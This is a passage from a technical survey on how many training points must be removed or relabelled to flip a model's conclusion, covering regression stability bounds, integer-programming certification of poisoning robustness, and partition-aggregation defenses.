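The heuristic uses the same numerator but divides by the sum of x² over all the points, so it underestimates the effect of removing points that contribute much of that sum.

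Suppose one point is at x = 10 with label 10, another at x = 1 with label 12, and five more at x = 1 with label −3. The slope is 97/106, or about 0.92. The heuristic estimates that removing the point at 10 would lower the slope by 0.08, and that removing the point labelled 12 would lower it by 0.10. With a budget of 1, it removes the point labelled 12, which leaves a slope of 0.81. But removing the point at 10 gives a slope of −0.5, so the stability is 1. Sorting by the product xy puts this point first, because its product is 100 and the next largest is 12.

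Because the heuristic only looks for counterexamples, it gives upper bounds on stability but no lower bounds. In a study of microcredit in Mexico, Broderick and colleagues found one household, out of about 16,500, whose removal changes the sign of the estimated effect on profits.

A greedy refinement by Kuschnig, Zens and Crespo Cuaresma removes the most influential point, refits, and repeats. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* compared it with several other methods on realistic data whose conclusions depend on less than 1% of the points. Only the greedy method passed every test, and some of the others failed even with a single covariate and a constant. But the greedy method never restores a point it has removed, so it can miss the most influential set. In a five-point example by Konrad and Kuschnig, the most influential single point does not belong to the most influential set of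 three.

### Adding a constant

Adding a constant to a regression with one covariate means fitting two coefficients. Subtracting the averages of x and y first gives the same slope without fitting a constant, but each removal changes the averages. Konrad and Kuschnig make this adjustment, and any adjustment for other covariates, only once, before removing points. Their method is therefore exact for the adjusted data but not for a full refit.

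In the three-point example, the regression with a constant has a slope of 0. The adjusted x values are −1, 0 and 1, and the adjusted labels are −1/3, 2/3 and −1/3. Removing the third point while keeping these values gives a slope of 1/3, but refitting a line to the two remaining points gives a slope of 1. A removal set found with the adjusted values held fixed is therefore a counterexample only if a full refit confirms it, and finding no such set does not prove the ordinary regression robust.

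If the covariate is either 0 or 1, such as whether a person received a treatment, a full refit has an exact shortcut. Freund and Hopkins (2023), in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, use the fact that the slope is the difference between the two groups' average outcomes. Suppose the treated group has the higher average. If j of the k removals are from this group, it is best to remove its j highest outcomes and the k − j lowest outcomes of the untreated group. Trying every j is fast once each group is sorted, and binary search over k finds the stability. The total time is on the order of n log n.

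Freund and Hopkins applied this to seven randomized trials of microcredit.

| Country | Points | Upper bound from the influence heuristic | Exact stability | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | 1,195 | 14 | 13 | 1.1% |
| Ethiopia | 3,113 | 1 | 1 | 0.03% |
| India | 6,863 | 6 | 6 | 0.09% |
| Mexico | 16,560 | 1 | 1 | 0.006% |
| Mongolia | 961 | 16 | 15 | 1.6% |
| Morocco | 5,498 | 11 | 11 | 0.2% |
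| Philippines | 1,113 | 9 | 9 | 0.8% |

The influence heuristic was right in five of the seven trials and the greedy method in all seven, but confirming this required an exact method.

A similar shortcut works for difference-in-differences studies, which compare how two groups change over time, with each individual's change used as the outcome. For a well-known study of minimum wages and fast-food employment with 384 pairs of observations, the exact method found a stability of 10 in less than a second. A general-purpose solver ran for half an hour and proved only that at least 6 removals were necessary.

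### Several covariates

With several covariates, a removal changes all the coefficients together. The coefficients fit the kept points best when the residuals satisfy one equation for each covariate. Let $w_i$ be 1 if point i stays and 0 if it goes. The equations are

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,X_{ij}\,\bigl(y_i-\langle X_i,\beta\rangle\bigr)=0\qquad\text{for } j=1,\dots,d$$

We want to keep as many points as possible while making the first coefficient zero. If we set $\beta_1=0$ and guess the other coefficients, every residual is known, so the least-squares equations are linear in the points' weights. If each weight may take any value from 0 to 1, finding the largest total weight is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. Subtracting this total from n gives the fewest removals for that guess, and the smallest result over all guesses is the stability.

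The hard part is searching over guesses. If the other coefficients are also unknowns, the equations contain products of weights and coefficients, so the problem is no longer linear.

#### Fractions of points

Fractional removal relaxes whole-point removal by also allowing points to be partly removed. If removing k whole points turns a positive coefficient negative, we can instead lower their weights gradually from 1 to 0. The coefficient changes continuously as long as the kept points still determine it, so it reaches zero along the way. Fractional stability therefore never exceeds whole-point stability. For the contributions 8, 6, 5, 3, −4 and −7 from the earlier sorting example, removing the 8 and half of the 6 brings the sum to zero, so the fractional stability is 1.5, compared with a whole-point stability of 2.

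The two are usually close when d is small. Moitra and Rohatgi note that some best solution has at most d + 1 weights strictly between 0 and 1. Removing those points entirely adds fewer than d + 1 to the count, although a refit still has to confirm that the coefficient changes sign. This kind of rounding worked on every dataset that Freund and Hopkins tried. In one microcredit trial, they found a fractional solution of 8.2 where the whole-point optimum was 9. (Their text calls the trial India, but their table gives 9 for the Philippines.)

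#### An exact method for a fixed number of covariates

Moitra and Rohatgi prove that an exact method decides whether the fractional stability is at most k in time $n^{O(d^3)}$, which is polynomial for any fixed d.

The proof again uses sorting. For a fixed guess of the coefficients, weights that satisfy all d equations exist exactly when no direction u rules them out. To test a direction u, we multiply each equation by the corresponding entry of u and add the results. Each point contributes one number to this sum. The best weights keep the n − k largest contributions, so they depend only on the order of the contributions. There are n! possible orders, but only $n^{O(d)}$ of them occur as the guess and the direction vary. The method lists these orders, then uses a general algorithm for systems of polynomial inequalities to answer the remaining question, which has only 2d − 1 unknowns.

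The method is of theoretical interest only. Ignoring the constant in the exponent, three covariates and 1,000 points would take 1,000²⁷, or 10⁸¹, steps.

#### Why the number of covariates matters

Moitra and Rohatgi translate the maximum feasible subsystem problem into regression to show that the exponent has to grow with d. In that problem, we have linear equations $\langle v_i,\lambda\rangle=c_i$ and want one λ that satisfies as many of them as possible. For each equation, they create a training point with covariates $(c_i,v_i)$ and label $c_i$.

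The coefficients (1, 0, …, 0) fit these points perfectly, so after any removal, every least-squares solution must fit all the kept points perfectly. If a solution's first coefficient is zero, the remaining coefficients λ must satisfy $\langle v_i,\lambda\rangle=c_i$ for every kept point. The fewest removals that permit a zero first coefficient therefore equals the fewest equations that any λ leaves unsatisfied. For example, the equations λ = 1, λ = 1 and λ = 2 become the points (1, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1), with labels 1, 1 and 2. At most two of these equations can hold together, and removing the third point lets the coefficients (0, 1) fit perfectly.

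Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no method solves the equation problem in time $n^{o(d)}$, so none can decide the stability of a regression that fast. The translation also gives a hardness result that needs only P ≠ NP. Given a network, the system has one unknown $\lambda_v$ per vertex. It contains the equations $\lambda_v=0$ and $\lambda_v=1$ for every vertex, each repeated more times than the network has edges, and the equation $\lambda_u+\lambda_v=1$ once for every edge. The solution that satisfies the most equations sets every unknown to 0 or 1, and it satisfies an edge's equation exactly when the two ends differ. It therefore splits the vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them, which solves the NP-hard maximum cut problem. So unless P = NP, no exact method decides stability for least squares in polynomial time when $d$ can grow.

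These regressions are unusual in that they fit their data perfectly and have many equally good solutions. The proof also does not rule out fast approximations.

#### Approximate answers

Moitra and Rohatgi give two approximation methods. The first divides the space of possible coefficients into roughly $n^d$ regions. Within each region, the residuals keep their signs and most change little in size, so a linear program closely approximates the true problem. The guarantee requires that, for any coefficients, at most εn points have residuals below a small multiple δ of the typical residual in the original fit. The estimate is then, with high probability, within 12εn + 1 of the fractional stability.

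This guarantee is too loose for small budgets. A regression with d coefficients can normally fit some d points exactly, so εn has to be at least d. Even with two covariates, the guaranteed error is therefore at least 25 points.

The second method solves the linear program for a finite grid of guesses. Its result is always an upper bound on the fractional stability, because every guess gives a possible removal. Under a stronger condition on the data, the result exceeds the stability by at most 3εn + 1.

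Moitra and Rohatgi modified both methods for their experiments. The accuracy theorems no longer apply to these versions, but on any dataset the first method still gives a valid lower bound and the second a valid upper bound.

### Tests on Boston house prices

Moitra and Rohatgi tested these versions on the Boston Housing dataset, which describes 506 census tracts. One regression estimated how the share of land zoned for large lots relates to house prices, controlling for the number of rooms and highway access. The grid method and the greedy method found sets of 38 to 40 tracts, about 8% of the data, whose removal eliminates the positive effect. The lower bound on the number of removals needed was 22.4, so the effect survives any removal of up to 22 tracts.

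Another regression controlled only for the crime rate. The greedy method removed 90% of the tracts before the effect disappeared, while the grid method removed only 27%. The lower bound was 8%. In 73% of the tracts, no land is zoned for large lots. The grid method removed all the others, which have very little crime. Zoning does not vary among the remaining tracts, so the data no longer determine its coefficient, and zero fits as well as any other value. Someone who counts only a clear reversal of sign as a change would not accept this counterexample.

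Moitra and Rohatgi also ran a regression for each of the 156 ordered pairs of covariates. In 116 of them, the upper bound was at most twice the lower bound. Some conclusions depended on fewer than 10 tracts, while others survived the removal of more than half the data.

Freund and Hopkins later gave the same 156 problems to Gurobi, a commercial optimization solver, which searched over weights and coefficients together. Its upper and lower bounds were within 1% of each other for 92% of the problems according to their results section, or 94% according to their introduction. Gurobi took about eight minutes for all the problems, compared with about twelve for Moitra and Rohatgi's methods.

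### Lower bounds with many covariates

The solver did much worse on larger regressions. On simulated data with 1,000 points, four covariates and a strong linear trend, it found a counterexample of 409 points but no useful lower bound. Freund and Hopkins obtained a lower bound of 102 by using eigenvalues to bound how much any small group of points can contribute. On real data, this eigenvalue method gave weak bounds or none.

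The lack of lower bounds has led published studies to mistake an upper bound for a lower bound. Eubank and Fresh, who studied incarceration after the end of Jim Crow, ran the influence heuristic and reported that reversing their result would require removing at least 19% of their 504 data points. Freund and Hopkins found 28 points, less than 6%, whose removal reverses it. Martinez, who studied whether dictatorships exaggerate economic growth, similarly reported at least 5%, but removing 110 of the 3,895 points, or 2.8%, is enough.

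Rubinstein and Hopkins found a way to prove useful lower bounds for regressions with hundreds of covariates. Their method, ACRE, starts from the exact effect of removing a set R. After rescaling the covariates so that $X^\top X$ is the identity matrix, the shift of the coefficients in a direction e is

$$\sum_{i\in R} r_i\,\langle X_i,e\rangle\;+\;\text{correction}$$

The first part is the influence heuristic's estimate, and sorting gives its exact maximum. The correction accounts for the way removals change $X^\top X$. ACRE proves that its size is at most

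$$\frac{M_1M_2}{1-M_3}$$

Here $M_1$ bounds the length of the sum of the vectors $r_iX_i$ over any k points, and $M_2$ does the same for the vectors $\langle X_i,e\rangle X_i$. $M_3$, which must be below 1, bounds the share of the data's total variation that any k points can supply in any direction. If the maximum of the first part plus the bound on the correction is smaller than the coefficient, removing k points cannot change the coefficient's sign.

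Each of the three bounds limits the length of a sum of k vectors. The squared length is the sum of k² inner products. For every vector, ACRE adds up its k largest inner products with the others, then adds the k largest of these totals. The inner products chosen for different vectors may involve different partners, so the result can be too high but never too low. As with the score ranges in Antidote, the bound allows the attacker to use the whole budget separately on each quantity.

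The lower bounds on stability hold for any dataset. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that they are nearly tight if the points are independent draws from a distribution without very heavy tails, the labels are a linear function of the covariates plus Gaussian noise, and the number of points n is much larger than the number of covariates d. Their proof also requires the removal budget to be below roughly the smaller of n/√d and n²/d², ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10,000 points and 100 covariates, that limit is about 1,000 removals.

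ACRE often fails when the covariates include categories, such as a yes-or-no column for each country. Removing every point in one country leaves that column with only zeros, which makes the bound on the correction infinite. A second method, OHARE, first subtracts each category's average from the other covariates and the labels. It then accounts for how removals change these averages and uses dynamic programming to find the worst division of the budget among the categories.

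For the growth study, which has 209 covariates in this analysis, OHARE gives a lower bound of 29 removals, so the stability is between 29 and 110. For seven regressions from a study of health insurance in Oregon, with 21,000 to 23,500 points each, the lower bounds ranged from 21 to 77, and the upper bounds were three to four times as high. These runs took seven to nine minutes each and used up to 52 gigabytes of memory, because the method stores several n × n matrices.

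### What makes a regression fragile

Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025), in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, prove that least squares coefficients barely move under any k removals if k is a very small share of n and the data are well behaved. The points must be independent, extreme values must be rare, and no covariate may be nearly a combination of the others. The largest possible shift in a given direction is then at most on the order of

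$$\frac{k}{n}\log\frac{n}{k}$$

If k is a fixed share of n, the shift does not disappear as the dataset grows. For a covariate and noise that are normally distributed, each with standard deviation 1, the formula of Azar and colleagues implies that removing the worst 1% of a large dataset shifts the coefficient by at least about 0.04. This would change the sign of a coefficient of 0.035, even though with 100,000 points that coefficient would be 11 standard errors above zero. Statistical significance therefore does not guarantee that a result survives removals, as Broderick and colleagues also point out. Standard errors shrink as data accumulate, but sensitivity to losing a fixed share of the data depends on the size of the effect relative to the noise.

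Some published results are more fragile than results from well-behaved data would be. Azar and colleagues examined six regressions from a study of Progresa, a Mexican program that gave cash to poor households. The regressions estimate the program's effect on consumption by poor households and by their ineligible neighbors in three survey periods. The next table gives OHARE's lower bounds and the greedy method's upper bounds. The last column gives the greedy result when squared error is replaced with the Huber loss, which grows more slowly for large residuals and so limits the influence of extreme values.

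| Households and period | Points | Least squares: lower bound | Least squares: upper bound | Huber loss: upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, 8 | 10,781 | 119 | 224 | 570 |
| Poor, 9 | 9,489 | 126 | 314 | 817 |
| Poor, 10 | 10,368 | 178 | 555 | 1,145 |
| Not poor, 8 | 4,543 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Not poor, 9 | 3,769 | 17 | 21 | 124 |
| Not poor, 10 | 4,191 | 20 | 26 | 162 |

In the fourth row, the two bounds for least squares are equal, so the stability is exactly 5. That estimate was not statistically significant in the original study. In the fifth row, the 21 removed households consumed 2,670 pesos on average, compared with 226 for the whole group, so a few extreme values account for the result.

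The Huber loss raised the upper bound in five of the six regressions, by a factor of two to six. The greedy method had to remove more points, but there are no lower bounds for the Huber loss, so smaller counterexamples may exist. Deleting outliers may not help, since Broderick and colleagues found that trimming extreme outcomes in the Progresa data does not always make the results less sensitive.

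In the growth study, the removed points came from only a few countries and years. Points from the same country are not independent, so the theorem of Azar and colleagues does not apply to them. Reversing the study's conclusion took over 50% more removals with the Huber loss than with least squares.

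## Solving the remaining cases with integer programming

When no shortcut fits a learner, a general-purpose solver can still search for a counterexample. We give each training point i a variable $s_i$ that equals 1 if the attacker tampered with the point and 0 if not, and write the learner as equations and inequalities. This turns the question into an integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Integer programming is NP-hard, so we can't expect any solver to be fast on every instance, but solvers are often much faster than trying every case.

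### Branch and bound

Most of these solvers, including the Gurobi software that Freund and Hopkins used for regressions, use branch and bound. The solver first lets the yes-or-no variables take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem is usually much easier to solve, and it still allows every real attack, so no real attack can do better than the relaxed optimum. If a variable comes out as a fraction, the solver splits the problem into one case where that variable is 0 and another where it is 1, and relaxes each case. It drops a case once the relaxed optimum for that case is no better than the best attack found so far.

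For example, take the learner that stores a network as lists of neighbors and answers "no" as long as any two of its training points are adjacent. Suppose there are four points, all adjacent to one another. At least one point of every pair has to go, so the smallest counterexample is the solution of

$$\text{minimize } s_1+s_2+s_3+s_4\quad\text{subject to } s_i+s_j\ge 1\text{ for every pair } i,j$$

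The relaxed solution removes half of each point, for a total of 2. Removing any three whole points also works, so the stability is 2 or 3. The solver then splits on the first point. If that point is kept, the other three must be removed, for a total of 3. If it is removed, the relaxed solution removes half of each of the others, for a total of 2.5. Only whole points can be removed, so this case also takes at least 3 removals. The stability is therefore 3, and the solver has examined two cases instead of all 16 subsets.

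At any time during the search, the best attack found so far gives an upper bound on stability, and the lowest relaxed total among the open cases gives a lower bound. In the example, stopping before the first split would prove that no single removal changes the answer. To decide robustness at a budget k, the solver can stop once the lower bound exceeds k or it finds an attack that removes at most k points.

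With the budget fixed, an integer program can also maximize the damage, such as the number of wrong predictions on a test set. The best attack found gives a lower bound on the worst possible damage, and the optimum of the relaxed program gives an upper bound.

One bound may be much tighter than the other, as in the simulated regression for which Gurobi found a counterexample but no useful lower bound.

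### Linear classifiers

Gupta and colleagues, who proved the problem NP-complete for linear classifiers, also wrote it as an integer program. Each training point $x_i$ has a label $y_i$ of −1 or +1, and the attacker wants the test point $x_t$ to get the label $y_t$. The unknowns are the weights w, the bias b and a variable $\delta_i$ for each training point, which is 1 if the attacker changes its label. The program minimizes the sum of the $\delta_i$ subject to

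$$y_t\,(w\cdot x_t+b)\ge\varepsilon$$

$$y_i\,(w\cdot x_i+b)+M\delta_i\ge\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } i$$

$$y_i\,(w\cdot x_i+b)-M(1-\delta_i)\le-\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } i$$

Here $M$ is a large constant and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny positive one. The top line requires the classifier to give the test point the wanted label. The middle line makes the classifier fit point $i$'s original label when $\delta_i$ is 0, and the bottom line makes it fit the opposite label when $\delta_i$ is 1. In each case, the other line has no effect because $M$ is larger than any score.

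The program does not model training, because the definition only requires that a suitable classifier exist. Under this definition, the minimum number of label changes equals the minimum number of removals, so a lower bound from the program also applies to removals, as long as the learner always fits its training data perfectly.

The constant M, which Gupta and colleagues set to 1,000, makes the relaxation weak. When $\delta_i$ can be a fraction, a value just over 0.001 is enough to allow a score of 1 on the wrong side. A thousand such points then count as about one label change instead of a thousand. The lower bound therefore starts near zero, and raising it takes so much branching that the full program is practical only for small training sets.

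#### Bounds for larger training sets

The RobustRange tool gets a lower bound for larger training sets by randomly dividing the points into parts, usually between 20 and 1,000 of them. It solves the program for each part separately and adds the results.

The sum cannot exceed the minimum for the whole training set. A classifier that achieves this minimum gives the test point the wanted label, so it is also a candidate in every part. The minimum for each part is therefore at most the number of errors this classifier makes there, and these errors add up to its total. If the solver runs out of time on one part, the lower bound it has reached there can replace that part's minimum in the sum.

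The sum may be far too low, because each part can use a different classifier. In the triangle example with the bias fixed at zero, the attacker needs two label changes. Suppose one part contains vertex points 1 and 2 and the edge point between them, and the other contains the remaining three points. The first part needs one change and the second needs none, so the bound is 1. If one part contains all the vertex points and the other contains all the edge points, the bound is 0.

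With d features, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels on d + 1 points. One of these is the test point, so a part with d or fewer training points normally contributes zero. Some of the text datasets have 768 features, and dividing 6,920 points into 20 parts leaves only 346 in each.

For the upper bound, RobustRange adds n + 1 copies of the test point to the training set, all with the label the attacker wants, and trains an ordinary linear classifier. If this classifier gives the test point that label, the original points it misclassifies form a set whose labels the attacker could change. RobustRange trains ten such classifiers and keeps the smallest set.

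#### Results on 15 datasets

Gupta and colleagues ran RobustRange on 15 datasets with 1,335 to 80,136 training points. On average, computing the upper bound took less than two minutes per test point, and computing the lower bound took less than four. The table shows seven of the datasets.

| Dataset | Features | Training points | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0 or 4 | 16 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 |
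| Letters, D or O | 16 | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38.2 |
| Clothing photos, pullover or shirt | 784 | 10,800 | 0.01 | 1,390 |
| Loan applications | 18 | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 |
| Emotion in text | 768 | 11,678 | 560 | 2,153 |
| Tweets | 300 | 18,000 | 7.7 | 4,256 |
| Census income | 41 | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 |

The average upper bounds ranged from 0.8% of the training points for the digits to 32% for the loans. The lower bounds were much weaker, with only four of the 15 averages above 1. The emotion dataset is a surprising exception, since its 768 features should make it easy to fit the labels in each part. The paper's text counts ten averages above zero, but its results table shows eleven.

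The lower bound can still be useful for individual inputs. On the census data, it was zero for about 85% of the test points but above 500 for 5% of them.

Some predictions are fragile. If an attacker relabels just two training zeros as fours, a linear classifier can fit all the training labels and classify one test image of a handwritten 0 as a 4. The prediction changes only if the learner then chooses such a classifier, which usually did not happen for the digits in the retraining tests described earlier.

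Cleaning the data first may not help. Gupta and colleagues tried a method that corrects suspicious labels using each point's nearest neighbors. It raised average robustness on two of the 15 datasets and lowered it on the rest.

### A whole training run in one program

Sosnin and colleagues encode the training procedure itself in the integer program. Their models are trained by gradient descent, which starts from initial weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on a small batch of training points.

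Their program has variables for each point's features and label after the attack. These can differ from the originals only if $s_i$ is 1, and at most k of the $s_i$ may be 1. The program also has variables for the model's weights $\theta^{(t)}$ after every update t, with the constraint

$$\theta^{(t)}=\theta^{(t-1)}-\frac{\alpha}{|B_t|}\sum_{i\in B_t} g_i^{(t)}$$

Here $B_t$ is the batch, α is the learning rate, and $g_i^{(t)}$ is the gradient for point i, the direction of weight change that increases the error on that point fastest. The last constraints compute the final model's predictions on a test set, and the solver maximizes the number of wrong predictions.

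For classification, Sosnin and colleagues use the hinge loss, which is zero for points on the correct side by a margin of at least 1. Such points do not affect the update, so the program needs a yes-or-no variable for each point every time it appears in a batch. Training on Iris, with 80 points, batches of 20 and four passes over the data, takes 16 updates and requires 320 of these variables.

The constraints also multiply unknowns together, because an attack can change both the data and the weights. The problem is easier once the network is trained and its weights are fixed. *FocusBranch* (2026) uses branch and bound to check whether changing 3 to 6 pixels of an input can alter a trained network's answer. It verified 2,799 of 3,189 candidate cases, with a limit of 30 minutes per case for most networks.

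#### How far the exact method gets

The formulation allows hidden layers, but Sosnin and colleagues tested it only on models with a single linear layer. They gave Gurobi an hour and eight processor threads for each problem.

One of the datasets, Halfmoons, consists of artificial points in two interlocking crescents, 100 for training and 40 for testing. For budgets below 6, the solver found the worst possible relabelling and proved that it was the worst. At larger budgets it ran out of time, but still gave a valid upper bound on the number of wrong predictions.

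There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 points out of 100. If each retraining takes a millisecond, trying them all would take about 21 hours on one processor, or less than three hours on eight. The solver was therefore faster than enumeration at this speed, but not much faster, and a model this small might train in even less time. With a budget of 6, there are about 1.2 billion combinations.

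A local search also swaps a few tampered points for clean ones, retrains many models at once on a graphics processor, and passes any stronger attack it finds to the solver, Gurobi. For budgets up to about 4, this search can try every possible relabelling and so prove which one is worst without Gurobi.

Sosnin and colleagues attribute the difficulty of larger budgets to a weaker relaxation. Their program uses large constants that work like M in the program for linear classifiers, and each constant has to cover every value that an attack could produce. With more tampered points, the weights can move further in each update, and these movements add up over training, so the constants have to be larger. A smaller fraction of a yes-or-no variable is then enough to get around a constraint. The relaxed solution therefore allows many more errors than any real attack could cause, and the solver has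 to split most cases further before it can drop them.

The constants are largest when the attacker can replace points with arbitrary ones. To make them smaller, Sosnin and colleagues keep the original points unchanged and add k extra points to represent the replacements. On Iris with a budget of 8, this and other ways of tightening the constants improved the upper bound faster but hardly helped to find attacks. The local search found strong attacks quickly.

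Integer programming can sometimes handle a large budget. On a regression dataset of 320 diabetes patients, Sosnin and colleagues found the attack that raises the training error the most by shifting 50 labels, each by up to 0.5. There are about 10⁵⁹ ways to choose the 50 labels. Their program needs no yes-or-no variables for the loss because the model is trained on squared error. With this loss, if only labels can change, each weight is a sum of fixed contributions from the labels, even after many updates. We could therefore check a single prediction without a solver by sorting the contributions, as with wrong labels in least squares.

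Interval methods such as *Abstract Gradient Training* bound the weights after each update instead of searching for attacks. They could guarantee only 0% accuracy in all of these experiments. The solver's bound is never weaker than theirs, even when the solver runs out of time.

#### One starting point and one data order

As with *Abstract Gradient Training*, the proof applies only to one set of initial weights and one order of the data. It also assumes that each tampered point keeps its place in the batches.

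The experiments also do not include removals. To add them, we could multiply the gradient of point i by $1-s_i$, so that a removed point has no effect on the updates. But the proof would then cover only retraining that keeps the remaining points in their original batches, and retraining on a smaller training set would normally regroup them.

### Very wide networks

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, avoid encoding every update by considering networks with infinitely wide layers. Training such a network with the hinge loss and a penalty on large weights gives the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM), an older kind of classifier that solves a single optimization problem. The SVM's prediction for an input x is the sign of

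$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q(x,x_i)$$

The number $Q(x,x_i)$ measures how similarly the network treats the inputs $x$ and $x_i$. It depends on the network's architecture but not on any labels. The coefficient $\alpha_i$ determines how much training point $i$ counts. It lies between 0 and a chosen cap $C$ and can depend on all the labels.

The best values of $\alpha_i$ satisfy a known set of conditions, so the program can describe the result of training without describing the steps. It needs three yes-or-no variables per training point, one for the label and two to record whether $\alpha_i$ is 0, C or in between. The method is exact for the SVM.

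*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) uses a similar program for attacks that change features instead of labels. Those attacks also change Q, so the program contains products of continuous unknowns. The method replaces these products with looser linear constraints, which makes it incomplete.

#### Tests on citation networks

Sabanayagam and colleagues mostly tested graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network using the features of each node and its neighbors. In a typical task, the nodes are scientific papers, the links are citations, and only a few papers have labels. Having few labels suits the method because the integer program grows with the number of labelled points.

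On Citeseer, with 120 labelled papers in six classes, a standard graph network classified 66% of the test papers correctly. When one training label could be wrong, only 10.7% of the test predictions were both correct and robust, and when two could be wrong, none were. For a simpler network without nonlinear steps, the figures were 35.3% and 9.3%. The solver took between one minute and half an hour per prediction.

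They also solved the joint problem of how many predictions a single attack can change, using a two-class version of another citation network, Cora-ML, with 20 labelled papers. With four wrong labels, no prediction was robust when checked on its own. But for several kinds of neural network, any one attack left more than 40% of the 50 test predictions unchanged. These joint problems took the solver 4.2 hours on average and, in rare cases, up to three days.

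For training sets this small, enumeration would be easier. With two classes, there are only 6,196 ways to change at most 4 of 20 labels, although Sabanayagam and colleagues call enumeration infeasible beyond one or two changes. An SVM with 20 training points trains almost instantly, and each trained SVM classifies all the test papers, so enumeration would solve the joint problem too. It is infeasible on Citeseer, where there are nearly 6 × 10¹³ ways to change six labels.

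#### What remains unproved for real networks

Real networks have a finite width. If the narrowest layer has w units, the network's output differs from the SVM's by at most on the order of

$$\frac{\ln w}{\sqrt{w}}$$

with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. But the constants in this bound are unknown, so a user cannot calculate how large the difference may be for a particular network. Suppose the solver shows that the SVM's score stays positive under every allowed attack. The real network's prediction is robust only if the lowest of these scores is greater than the unknown difference. The method therefore gives evidence about a real network but not a proof. Its advantage over encoding the whole training run is that the result does not depend on one particular random seed.

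### When the program reduces to sorting

The integer program for wide networks can handle only a few hundred training points, according to Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. They prove that it is unnecessary if the cap C is small enough. If

$$C\cdot\max_i\sum_{j=1}^{n}|Q(x_i,x_j)|\le 1$$

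then every $\alpha_i$ equals C, whatever the labels are. All training points count equally, and the prediction is the sign of the sum of $y_i\,Q(x,x_i)$. Each point makes a fixed contribution, and changing its label reverses the sign of that contribution. Sorting the contributions therefore gives the exact number of label changes needed. For the contributions 8, 6, 5, 3, −4 and −7 from the earlier example, relabelling the first point turns the total from 11 to −5, so one change is enough.

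Sorting also works for removals. Taking points out can only lower the left side of the condition, so the remaining points still count equally.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues applied this to CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. Some test predictions were still provably correct with up to 1,000 wrong labels, or 2% of the training set. They found that accuracy remained competitive, although a small cap can reduce it.

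The result again assumes infinite width, and the model is simple. A separate network, trained without labels, first turns each image into a list of features. The wide network then classifies these features. It has one hidden layer and no nonlinear steps, so its output is a linear function of the features. In effect, each training image adds to the score of its own label by an amount that depends on its similarity to the input. Wrong labels cannot affect the features, because the separate network never uses labels. But if that network learned from the same images, removing some of them could change the features, and the sorting rule would no longer cover the whole learner.

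## Training on separate parts so that damage can be counted

Verifying a given learner may be hard, but someone who has not yet trained a model can choose a learner that is easy to verify. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, build one from any kind of model, including deep neural networks. They divide the training set into m separate parts, train one model on each part, and predict the label with the most votes. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, call voting among models trained on different parts or random samples the most popular strategy for provable robustness to poisoning. The proofs hold with certainty when the parts are fixed, but usually only with high probability when the samples are random.

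### Counting the votes

A hash of each training point decides which part the point belongs to. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by m, the number of parts. This assignment must depend only on the point itself. If the learner assigned points to the parts in rotation, removing the first point would move every later point to a different part and could change every model.

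The models must not share information in any other way either. Levine and Feizi sort the points in each part before training, so that the original order doesn't matter, and give each part a fixed random seed. They also corrected earlier code that normalized the images with constants computed from the whole training set, which would have let one image affect every model.

With these precautions, adding or removing one point changes only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the leading label a to a rival b. This narrows the gap by two, just as replacing a voter does in a nearest-neighbor rule. Let $v_a$ and $v_b$ be the numbers of votes, and let $t_b$ be 1 if b wins ties against a and 0 if a does. After k changes, a still leads b by at least $v_a-v_b-2k$ votes, and it wins as long as this is no less than $t_b$. The prediction is therefore robust at budget k if

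$$k\;\le\;\min_{b\neq a}\left\lfloor\frac{v_a-v_b-t_b}{2}\right\rfloor$$

Levine and Feizi number the labels and let the lower number win ties.

For example, suppose 50 models vote 35 to 15. Changing ten votes can at worst produce a 25-25 tie. If the leader wins ties, the prediction is robust at k = 10, so its stability is at least 11. If the rival wins ties, the prediction is robust only at k = 9. With 50,000 training points, there are about 2.7 × 10⁴⁰ ways to remove up to ten of them, but the proof requires counting only 50 votes.

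Replacing a point counts as two changes, because the old and new points may belong to different parts. Changing a label counts as one change if the hash ignores labels. The proof also covers inputs containing a trigger, a pattern that an attacker has taught the model to respond to. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this protects against such attacks as long as the trigger has no effect on models trained on clean data.

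### The cost in accuracy

Each model is trained on only a small share of the data. The table shows how this affected accuracy in Levine and Feizi's experiments. GTSRB contains photographs of 43 kinds of traffic signs. The last column gives the largest number of additions and removals at which at least half of the test images were both correctly classified and provably robust.

| Dataset | Parts | Points per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median budget |
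|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Even if all the models agree, the bound cannot exceed m/2. Using more parts raises this limit but makes the models worse and the votes closer. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 parts raised the limit from 25 to 125 but lowered the median budget from 9 to 5.

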